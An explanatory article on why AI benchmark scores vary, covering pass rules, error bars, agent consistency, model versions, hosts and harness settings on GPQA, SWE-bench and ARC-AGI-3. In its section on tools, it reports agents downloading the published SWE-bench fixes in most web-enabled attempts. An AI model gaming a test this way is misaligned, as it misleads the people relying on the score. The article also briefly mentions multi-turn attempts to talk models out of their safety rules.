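*Prompting Science Report 1*, a March 2025 report from the Wharton School, shows how pass rules affect scores on GPQA Diamond. Meincke and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, neither of which was the most advanced model available at the time. They asked each model all 198 questions 100 times with each of four prompts, at temperature zero. They applied three pass rules, which required a model to answer a question correctly all 100 times, at least 90 times or at least 51 times.

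With the standard prompt, GPT-4o passed about 30%, 36% and 47% of the questions under the three rules. These scores are 5, 11 and 22 points above the 25% that Meincke and colleagues took as the score for random guessing, but the 5-point difference was not statistically significant. About a third of the questions that GPT-4o usually got right were ones it sometimes got wrong. GPT-4o mini scored 5, 8 and 14 points above 25%, and only the 14-point difference was significant.

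The strictest result puts GPT-4o no higher than the 25% expected from chance on a test that people call PhD-level, but that figure applies only to someone who guesses once per question and repeats the same letter every time. Someone who guesses afresh on every attempt has a 0.25¹⁰⁰ chance of getting a question right 100 times in a row, which is effectively zero, and would get at least 51 out of 100 right on fewer than one in ten million questions.

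A model at temperature zero may behave somewhat like that on questions it can't answer, so some of GPT-4o's perfect records could be repeated lucky guesses. But the results for GPT-4o mini show how misleading the 25% line can be. Under three of the four prompts, it got between 15% and 17% of the questions right all 100 times, which is significantly worse than guessing by the report's statistics. Yet that is around 30 questions with a perfect record, and someone who guessed anew each time would have none. The experiment is good evidence that these two models were inconsistent, but only weak evidence that they knew no more than a guesser.

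Two of the prompts differed only in whether they began with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's success rate under the two prompts differed by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, even for the most extreme of 198 questions. Such differences nearly canceled out over the whole test, and GPT-4o showed no significant overall difference under any of the three rules. GPT-4o mini scored about six points higher with "Please" under the 51% rule.

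Removing the instruction about how to format the answer had a clearer effect. It lowered the share of questions answered correctly every time by about 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12 for GPT-4o mini, but hardly changed the share that each model got right most of the time, which is all that a majority rule measures. The instruction seems to have made the answers more consistent without improving the usual answer.

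### Error bars on a 198-question test

A score also depends on which questions happen to be on the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool of similar ones. For a model that gets 85% of 198 questions right, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, each way, so the model's score on the whole pool is plausibly between 80% and 90%.

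The Diamond questions are not a random sample, however, so the interval strictly covers only other questions that would have passed the same selection rule. It does not measure how well the model would do in chemistry or physics generally.

Five points is small compared with the best models' current lead over OpenAI's recruited PhDs, but large compared with the gaps between those models. Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, which is 3.5 points (seven questions) above the 88.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 pro. If each score came from a single pass, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. This gives a margin of about 6 points either way, so the lead could easily be chance.

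That calculation doesn't account for both models having answered the same 198 questions. An unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. A **paired comparison** removes this shared effect by subtracting one model's mark from the other's on each question and averaging the differences. The standard error becomes √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B), where r is the correlation between the two models' marks. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin for Gemini and GPT-5 would shrink from 6 points to about 4, and Google's lead would still fall within it. Readers can't do this calculation from two published percentages, which is one reason Miller recommends that companies report the paired differences and correlations themselves.

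Repeated runs also narrow the margin, but only up to a point. As in Brittlebench, the variance splits into a part between questions, V_Q, and a part within them, V_A, except that the second part here comes only from randomness in the answers. With n questions and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(V_Q + V_A / K) / n

More runs shrink only the second term. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, so that V_Q is 1/12 and V_A is 1/6. On a 198-question test, the margin would then be 7 points with one run, 4.9 with four and 4.3 with sixteen. No number of runs would bring it below 4 points, because the remainder comes from the choice of questions and can be reduced only by adding more of them. Epoch AI's result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits this pattern, with a standard error of 3 points even after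 sixteen runs.

Evaluators can easily overstate the benefit of repeating a test. Sixteen runs of GPQA Diamond produce 3,168 replies, and using that number as n in the formula gives a margin of 1.2 points for a model at 85%, instead of the 5 points given by the 198 questions. That margin is too small because 16 replies to one question are not 16 separate pieces of evidence about what the model knows. Miller recommends averaging the replies to each question first, then calculating the standard error from the 198 averages. Groups of related questions cause a similar problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored this grouping.

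Miller advises against lowering the temperature as an easier way to get steady scores, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single word, and its chance of being right at temperature 1 is spread evenly across questions between a third and 100%. Its average score is 67%. At temperature zero, it always gives its more probable answer, so it is certain to get a question right if its chance was above one half and wrong if it was below. The average rises to 75%, although the model's knowledge has not changed. The variance between questions also grows about fivefold, and repeating the runs cannot reduce it. For one-word answers, temperature zero works much like a majority vote.

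### Repeated runs of AI agents

Most of the recent evidence on consistency comes from agents, which are models connected to software, called a harness, so that they can take actions such as browsing the web or changing a booking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models released over 18 months, then extended the study to 15 models released over 24 months, from Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on questions that take several steps and often a web search. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24, which contained errors.

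The researchers ran each task five times. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models did not offer that setting and ran on their providers' defaults. For each task, they calculated **outcome consistency** as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website, the formula in the first version mistakenly gave a zero to every task whose runs did not all succeed or all fail. The consistency scores of 30% to 75% that circulated with that version are therefore too low.

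Accuracy still rose much faster than consistency with the corrected formula. Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, completed 20.5% of the airline tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.76, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, completed 79.5% with a consistency of 0.83, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Accuracy nearly quadrupled, while consistency rose by 0.07, too little to distinguish from chance on 26 tasks.

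These figures understate how much more dependable the agents became, because an agent that fails a task every time scores as high on consistency as one that always succeeds. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent solves 12.9% of the tasks and the most accurate solves 79.2%, yet both have a consistency of 0.84. The chance that an agent succeeds twice in a row on the same task, which is the average of p², is closer to what a user cares about. It can be calculated from the published figures, since (2p − 1)² equals 4p² − 4p + 1 and the average of p is the accuracy. On the airline tasks, it is roughly 15% for Claude 3 Haiku, whose consistency came mostly from repeated failure, and 75% for GPT-5.5.

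Progress was weaker on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of them, with an overall consistency of 0.61, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Its overall consistency on the airline tasks was 0.84. This measure also includes how much the agent's actions and costs varied from run to run. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

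Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, on a measure that covers consistency as well as rewording, tool faults and how well an agent's confidence matches its results. But they were not significantly more consistent on the airline tasks, and their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. They tried only one harness for each benchmark, and a different one might change these patterns.

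In *New Paper*, an article about the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that unreliability may help to explain why agents have had only gradual economic effects while their benchmark scores have risen sharply. They also give reasons why they might be wrong. An agent that is right often enough may not need to fail predictably, although they would want at least 99.9% accuracy before letting one act alone where mistakes have serious consequences. Reliability may also still be improving quickly, even though it has improved more slowly than accuracy. If the trend they measured continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable within three years. They doubt that the trend will continue that way, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

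## Which model was tested: versions, product tiers and hosts

Repeating a test helps only if the same model answers each time, which is hard to confirm with commercial AI products. A name like ChatGPT or GPT-5.6 covers several models, and companies replace them every few months, sometimes without changing the name. Someone who reads that GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on GPQA Diamond and then asks ChatGPT a physics question may well get an answer from a different model.

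### One name, several models

AI companies often release models of different sizes under one name, because larger models are usually more capable but cost more to run. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Sol was the most powerful, Luna was built for speed, and Terra was a compromise between the two.

Which model people get depends largely on what they pay. In August, OpenAI made Luna the default for free users and gave them unlimited text chats, according to its announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Luna was the smallest model in its family and the only one free accounts could use, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was updating Sol for paying users of ChatGPT's Chat tab to make it more focused and more reliable with facts.

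OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the September launch announcement, includes only one of the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol then in use in its tables. According to a footnote, it is the version in Codex (OpenAI's programming agent), ChatGPT Work (its tool for longer tasks) and the API, which lets other companies' software use the model. The version in Chat is "slightly different". According to another note, OpenAI ran its GPT models in its research environment or through the API, where output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's because the system prompts and tools are different.

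OpenAI does not give the size of either difference. It reports 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.0% for Astra on GPQA Diamond, a gap of about three questions. A change OpenAI would call slight could easily be that large.

Only paying customers got Astra, and at first even they could not use GPT-6 in the Chat tab, as TechRadar's *GPT-6 just exposed something confusing about ChatGPT* pointed out. The announcement compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and with models from Anthropic and Google, but has no column for Luna, the model free users had at the time.

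Free users and subscribers to the low-cost Go plan have been getting GPT-6 Luna since 8 October 2026. The more expensive plans began getting GPT-6 Sol a day earlier, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026). Six weeks later, OpenAI was rolling out a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for the Chat tab (Levytam, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, 2026).

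Even people on the same plan can have different models. OpenAI's *Catatan rilis* (2026), the Indonesian edition of its release notes, says that some Plus and Pro subscribers may see GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at a lighter setting.

One published score can also include answers from two models. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, it used Claude Opus 5 as a fallback for requests that Anthropic's service refused. The 58.1% listed for Fable 5.1 therefore depends partly on Opus 5, which scored 56.4% by itself.

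### The router at the GPT-5 launch

When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, a program called a **router** chose between its quick and slower models. A router can save money by sending easy questions to the cheaper model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* describes GPT-5's router as choosing among four variants, with an optional thinking mode for harder tasks.

When a product uses a router to choose which model answers each question, its score depends on the router's choices. Suppose the reasoning model gets 85% of a set of hard questions right and the quick model gets 65%. If the router sends four-fifths of the questions to the reasoning model, the product scores 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 65%, or 81%. If a fault sends every question to the quick model, the product scores 65%, although neither model has changed.

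On GPT-5's launch day, the router, which Sam Altman called the "autoswitcher", was out of action for part of the day, "and the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber", he wrote the next day in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces. Altman promised that GPT-5 would seem smarter from then on. He said OpenAI was also adjusting how the router made its decisions and would make it clearer which model was answering. Plus subscribers would be able to go back to the older GPT-4o.

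Altman had an obvious interest in blaming a temporary fault, and his post included no measurements. But his explanation is plausible, and it bears on both the mockery of GPT-5 and its marketing. Healy's "blueberry" chat dates from launch day, so the fault may have affected it, though the quick model could also have made that mistake with the router working normally. Altman had promised a PhD-level expert to people who would mostly use GPT-5 through the router, but the GPQA score in the announcement came from GPT-5 pro.

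OpenAI later stopped using the router for most users. In December 2025, it made GPT-5.2 Instant the default for free and Go users and stopped switching them automatically to a reasoning model. Gizbot's *OpenAI Reportedly Shifts Free and Go ChatGPT Tiers to Cheaper AI Model* describes the change as a possible way to cut costs. Since August 2026, free users have had a "Think" button for harder questions. Paying users got a slider for reasoning effort and a single model in place of the separate "Instant" and "Thinking" models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026).

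Both arrangements leave the choice to the user. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* suggests that more controls are unlikely to help much, since people largely ignored the earlier menu for choosing a model. If free users ignore the Think button too, most of their answers will come from the smallest model at its ordinary setting.

### Names that move to a new snapshot

Developers who use the API can often request a dated snapshot, or they can use a general name that the company redirects whenever it has a newer model. GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, appeared in the API as "chat-latest", according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI brings ChatGPT deeper into work tools, voice and browser workflows*. An evaluator who records only that name can't tell later which model produced the score. Even an evaluator who records the exact name can't rerun the test once the model is withdrawn. In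 ChatGPT, paying users could keep the older GPT-5.3 Instant for only three months.

In the best-known study of such changes, from July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of Stanford and Berkeley compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. They asked each whether 500 numbers were prime. The March snapshot got 97.6% right and the June snapshot 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing also fell, from 52% to 10%. Many users who thought ChatGPT had been getting worse took this as proof.

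Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later worked on the agent reliability study, objected that the results showed changed behavior rather than lost ability. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". They argued that GPT-4 had mostly switched from one habitual answer to the other. In the programming test, the June snapshot had started wrapping its code in formatting marks that chat windows use to display code. The evaluators ran each reply unedited, and the marks stopped the programs from running, whether or not the code was correct.

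Chen and colleagues then added 500 numbers that were not prime. Accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, so the first objection did not fully explain the drop. They attributed part of it to the June snapshot not working through the problem step by step when prompted to. This was again a change in behavior, but it mattered to anyone whose software relied on the old behavior. A prompt chosen for one snapshot may therefore not suit the next.

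OpenAI's own tests of its October 2026 models show that an update can make a model better on some measures and worse on others. *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), a Chinese news article from 华尔街见闻, summarizes OpenAI's safety report, in which GPT-6 Sol and Luna did better than their GPT-5.6 predecessors on almost all measures of factual accuracy. But the free model's score fell from 0.927 to 0.734 on a test of whether it avoids encouraging emotional dependence in teenagers. Its answers on HealthBench Professional also grew from an average of 2,920 characters to 5,289. A longer answer has more chances to include what the graders are looking for, which is presumably why OpenAI adjusts its published scores on that test for length.

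The safety report also distinguishes the October versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna from versions released in September. The October versions scored slightly lower at resisting users who try over several messages to talk a model out of its safety rules. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but anyone who tested "GPT-6 Sol" that autumn would still need to record which version they tested.

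### When the tested version is not the released one

Sometimes the public never gets the version that was tested. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised a score that put it second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score came from an experimental version tuned for chat, as Meta noted in its announcement, but Meta did not release that version. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

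LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters. Meta replied that it experimented with many custom variants and that this one, optimized for chat, happened to do well on the leaderboard. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumor that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed some of the complaints about quality to hosting services that had not yet set the model up properly, which he expected to take several days.

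OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, when the model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing power. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the released o3 was a different model from the preview and was tuned for chat and other products.

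The released model also scored lower than the preview on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had reported over 25% for the preview, and Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimized the released version for speed and practical use. Epoch AI said OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems, so the gap does not measure how much weaker the released model was.

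These scores are now far out of date, since GPT-6 Astra gets 98.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. But for about four months, o3's reputation was based on a model that the public never got to use.

### The same model on different servers

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, and many companies sell access to the same models. To test whether the choice of host affected the score, Epoch AI ran five open models on GPQA Diamond through a range of providers, keeping everything else the same, and averaged four runs for each.

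Scores differed between providers for every model. The widest published range was for GLM-4.6, then a new Chinese model. It scored around 80% on the best hosts and under 40% on the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which reproduces Epoch AI's chart of 15 providers. On this test, the higher score is above that of the PhDs OpenAI recruited, and the lower is little better than that of the non-specialists.

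Much of the damage had nothing to do with what the model knew. Epoch AI found several kinds of fault:

- Some hosts rejected requests because too many were arriving.
- Some returned empty or cut-off answers, although the model had not reached its length limit.
- Some advertised a higher limit than they allowed, so the model ran out of space before it finished.
- Amazon's Bedrock did not receive the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. The model therefore performed the same at all three levels.

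The length limit matters most for reasoning models because their outputs are so long. Testing OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model properly on GPQA Diamond requires a limit above 32,000 tokens, so Epoch AI left out hosts that could not provide one. Including them might have made the model look bad at science.

Epoch AI tried each failed request up to three times before counting it as a wrong answer. Under this rule, a model that would get 80% of questions right scores 40% if half of its replies never arrive. Epoch AI doesn't normally count errors this way in its published benchmark results, but did so here to show how much trouble hosts can cause. The lowest scores therefore reflect the quality of the service as much as the quality of the answers, though incomplete replies are a problem for customers too.

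Connecting to a host through an intermediary can cause additional errors. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on some hosts, including Fireworks, which Epoch AI connected to directly. When Epoch AI used OpenRouter as an intermediary, Fireworks rejected some requests and returned some answers empty or cut off.

The message format software uses to communicate with the model can also affect its score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on the customer service test τ-bench between its own format and the standard one that most providers support. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on a programming test from its newer format. A likely reason is that some formats return the model's earlier reasoning to it at each step and others drop it.

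Performance also depends on how the host runs the model. Hosts use different software, and some store a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory, a technique called **quantization** that can reduce accuracy. Customers usually can't check for this because the available methods require a correctly configured copy of the model for comparison and settings that not every host lets customers control.

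The developer's own service is the natural reference, but evaluators with private test questions may not want to send them there. Epoch AI therefore works hard to reproduce known scores on any other host before trusting it. It found that hosts served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. People most want to know how good a model is when it is new, which is thus also when it is most likely to get a misleadingly low score.

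### Faults in the developer's own service

Models that only their developers and a few large cloud companies run can have similar problems. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began complaining that its answers had become worse or inconsistent. The company eventually found three bugs. According to its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), the first affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with the effect growing in the last week. Another affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September.

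The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. The second sometimes put stray characters into answers, such as Thai or Chinese in a reply to an English question, or broke the code Claude was writing. The third sometimes made the software pick the wrong tokens when selecting the most probable next ones. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025), so a fault could affect only some customers.

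Many users suspected that Anthropic was serving a weaker model to save money when demand was high. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's denial that it ever lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Anthropic also admitted it took too long to notice the problem, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

An ordinary benchmark could easily have missed the first bug, which affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, according to InfoQ. If the bug cut the chance of a correct answer on those requests from 80% to 60%, the average score would fall by 3.2 points (0.16 × 20). The standard error of a single GPQA Diamond run at 80% is 2.8 points, so the drop would look like an ordinary bad run. A user whose requests kept going to the wrong servers would have noticed a much larger decline.

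The bugs affected the API as well as the chatbot, so an evaluator who tested Claude that month could have recorded a score that was slightly too low. In the spring of 2026, a different set of problems affected Anthropic's products but not its API. Users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

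- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Users could change it back, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began deleting Claude's old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The deletion was supposed to happen once, but a bug repeated it at every later turn. Claude kept working while losing track of why it had made its earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
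- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final replies. Anthropic removed it four days later.

Anthropic had tested the word limits for several weeks without finding any harm. It found a 3% drop on one test, for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only when it ran a broader set of tests and removed lines of the system prompt one at a time. It also could not reproduce the other problems at first. Two unrelated internal experiments helped hide the reasoning bug, and each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like the usual mix of good and bad feedback.

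Some users gathered their own evidence, including an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). A standard benchmark run through the API would not have detected the problem, because the model there had not changed. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly and to have more of its staff use the exact version of the program that customers use.

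## Reasoning effort, tools and the software around the model

Two of the three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 affected how long the model reasoned and how much of its earlier reasoning it could still see. Evaluators must also choose these settings when they test a model, along with the tools it can use. These choices matter most for agents, which may need hundreds of steps to finish a task and can lose track of it at any step.

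### What more effort adds

A model does a similar amount of computation for every token it writes, so the longer reasoning produced at higher effort means more computation on the same question. Longer reasoning also lets the model try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. Customers generally pay for the reasoning text, even though they see only a summary of it or nothing.

The first increase in effort often helps the most. In June 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested Claude Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the visual puzzles that earned o3 its reputation. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports scores of 62.2% at low effort, 71.7% at medium and 72.1% at high, at a cost per puzzle of $1.68, $2.39 and $2.74. The run at maximum effort did not finish because requests timed out. On the easier original puzzles, going from high to maximum effort added half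 a percentage point and more than doubled the cost. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describe this leveling off as typical.

More reasoning effort doesn't help with every question. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists that model's results on 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The model solved eight puzzles at maximum effort that it missed at high effort, but it also solved three at high effort that it missed at maximum effort. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

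### What tools add

A harness gives a model a tool by describing it in the prompt. When the model writes a request in the right format, such as a few lines of code to run, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. A model that might make a mistake in a long calculation can then have a program do the calculation.

GPT-6 Astra made extensive use of code on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, when ARC Prize gave it a harness in which it could run its own programs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict where patrols would move and check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested could not run code or use a scratch pad.

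Web access can change what a test measures. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and the projects' own fixes are on the internet. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that agents running DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts when they had web access. Liu and Han discarded those runs and took the agents offline.

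Taking tools away sometimes makes little difference. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 solved at most one more or one fewer of 45 hard SWE-bench problems than usual. It could presumably do the same work with the remaining tools.

Even so, the harness can change how a model approaches a task. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 inspected images in 3% of cases under Claude Code and 62% under another harness. The model could solve every task under at least one of the harnesses tried, so choosing the best harness for each task after seeing the results would give a score of 100%. This is equivalent to counting a task as passed if at least one of several attempts succeeds, with each attempt using a different harness.

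### What a model can see at each step

A language model doesn't retain earlier requests, so at each step the harness sends it all the information it should use, normally the system prompt, tool descriptions and a record of the work so far. The model replies with an action, and the harness carries it out, adds the result to the record and sends everything again. Liu and Han measured 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step in Claude Code, compared with 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness.

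The record eventually outgrows the **context window**, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Harnesses deal with this in several ways:

- mini-SWE-agent stops. This ended 11 of 45 attempts in one of Liu and Han's runs with a Qwen model, though most were on tasks that the model also failed in other harnesses.
- **Truncation** deletes the oldest messages.
- **Compaction** replaces the record with a summary, which saves space but can lose details.
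- In OpenAI's Codex, Astra can keep running notes and search earlier parts of the conversation, according to OpenAI's launch announcement.

The harness also determines whether the model gets its private reasoning back at the next step or only its visible reply.

### The ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much these choices can matter. It is a set of turn-based games played on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game has several levels that build on one another, and at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. ARC Prize has made 25 games public, uses 55 to test commercial models and reserves another 55 for its competition.

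ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of moves a typical successful human player made by the number the model made, then squaring the result. If a person needs 10 moves and the model needs 20, the model gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Squaring the ratio makes the score very sensitive to wasted moves, such as those a model makes when it has forgotten what it already tried. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits how much one lucky shortcut can raise the score.

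The best models scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt ended, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." A model could therefore keep notes between turns, but only in its visible reply.

ARC Prize avoided elaborate harnesses because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who designed the harness. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Its designers had evidently supplied a strategy that worked in some games and not in others.

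The simple setup also had problems. In June, ARC Prize reported that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, often replied with only the next move, such as "ACTION1", and no notes for later turns. ARC Prize reworded the prompt to say that notes would carry over, but did not retest the six models it had already scored, which would have cost an estimated $40,000. Scores from before and after June are therefore not strictly comparable, even though both came from the official harness.

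### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test in July 2026. OpenAI found this puzzling because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software around the model.

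The harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see its past moves and a few brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. As a result, Sol had to work out the game again at each turn, with less and less of the early evidence.

Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT and Codex. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. Sol spent less time on each move because it no longer had to start from scratch. Bigio and Sanders estimate from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48%, so a score of 100% is well above ordinary human play.

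OpenAI published this five days after Claude Opus 5 set the official record of 30.2%, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the two scores. However, Opus 5's score is from the 55 non-public games, while OpenAI's score for Sol is from the public ones. With the official harness, Sol had scored almost twice as high on the public games as on the non-public ones. ARC Prize also tested Opus 5 only at high effort because time was short. OpenAI's experiment is good evidence that the official harness had lowered Sol's score, but it does not show that Sol played better than Opus 5.

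### Astra under both harnesses

By September, ARC Prize had two official harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations. For Astra, it preserved the model's private reasoning and used compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra on the 55 non-public games at every effort level and with reasoning turned off.

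| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra's score rose by 45 points from low to maximum effort with the Standard harness. With the adapter, all six scores were within 3.2 points of one another, and the lowest was 34 points above the best Standard score. OpenAI's launch announcement used the 99.9% scored at high effort with the adapter. That was 1.3 points higher than the score at maximum effort, but the difference could easily be chance.

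Effort probably stopped mattering because Astra no longer had to repeat its work. With the Standard harness, it had to reconstruct its understanding of the game from the screen and its notes at every move, and at low effort it did not think for long enough to do this well. With the adapter, a rule it had worked out on the fifth move was still available on the fiftieth, so a little thinking at each move could add up to a full understanding of the game. More effort might still help on harder games, since the adapter scores on these games are already so close to 100% that they have little room to rise.

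This explanation doesn't fully account for the run with reasoning turned off. Astra's score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, although it presumably had little or no private reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain must come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses.

With the Standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but it may be because the harness keeps the model's visible replies and discards its private reasoning. A model with reasoning turned off has to do any thinking in its visible reply, so the harness keeps thoughts that it might discard at low effort.

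Notes were especially important in the Standard harness, and Astra's were unusually good. Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game. For example, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the player's position, empty hands and direction. A model that understood the games equally well but took worse notes would have scored lower.

More reasoning effort often made the test cheaper to run. With the Standard harness, maximum effort cost about half as much as no reasoning, probably because a model that works out how to play a game makes fewer moves, and each move requires another request. Even the cheapest run cost about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

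### One interface or each company's own

ARC Prize wants to test models through a common interface so that differences in score come from the models. It also argues that an artificial general intelligence should not need special help with each new task. Its human testers started without training, strategies or outside tools, and it wanted to test models on similar terms.

OpenAI wants tests to run its models under the same conditions as its products. It trains the models to rely on their earlier reasoning and lets them keep that reasoning in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test that removes it measures a configuration that few customers use. OpenAI also says that neither setting was specific to ARC-AGI-3.

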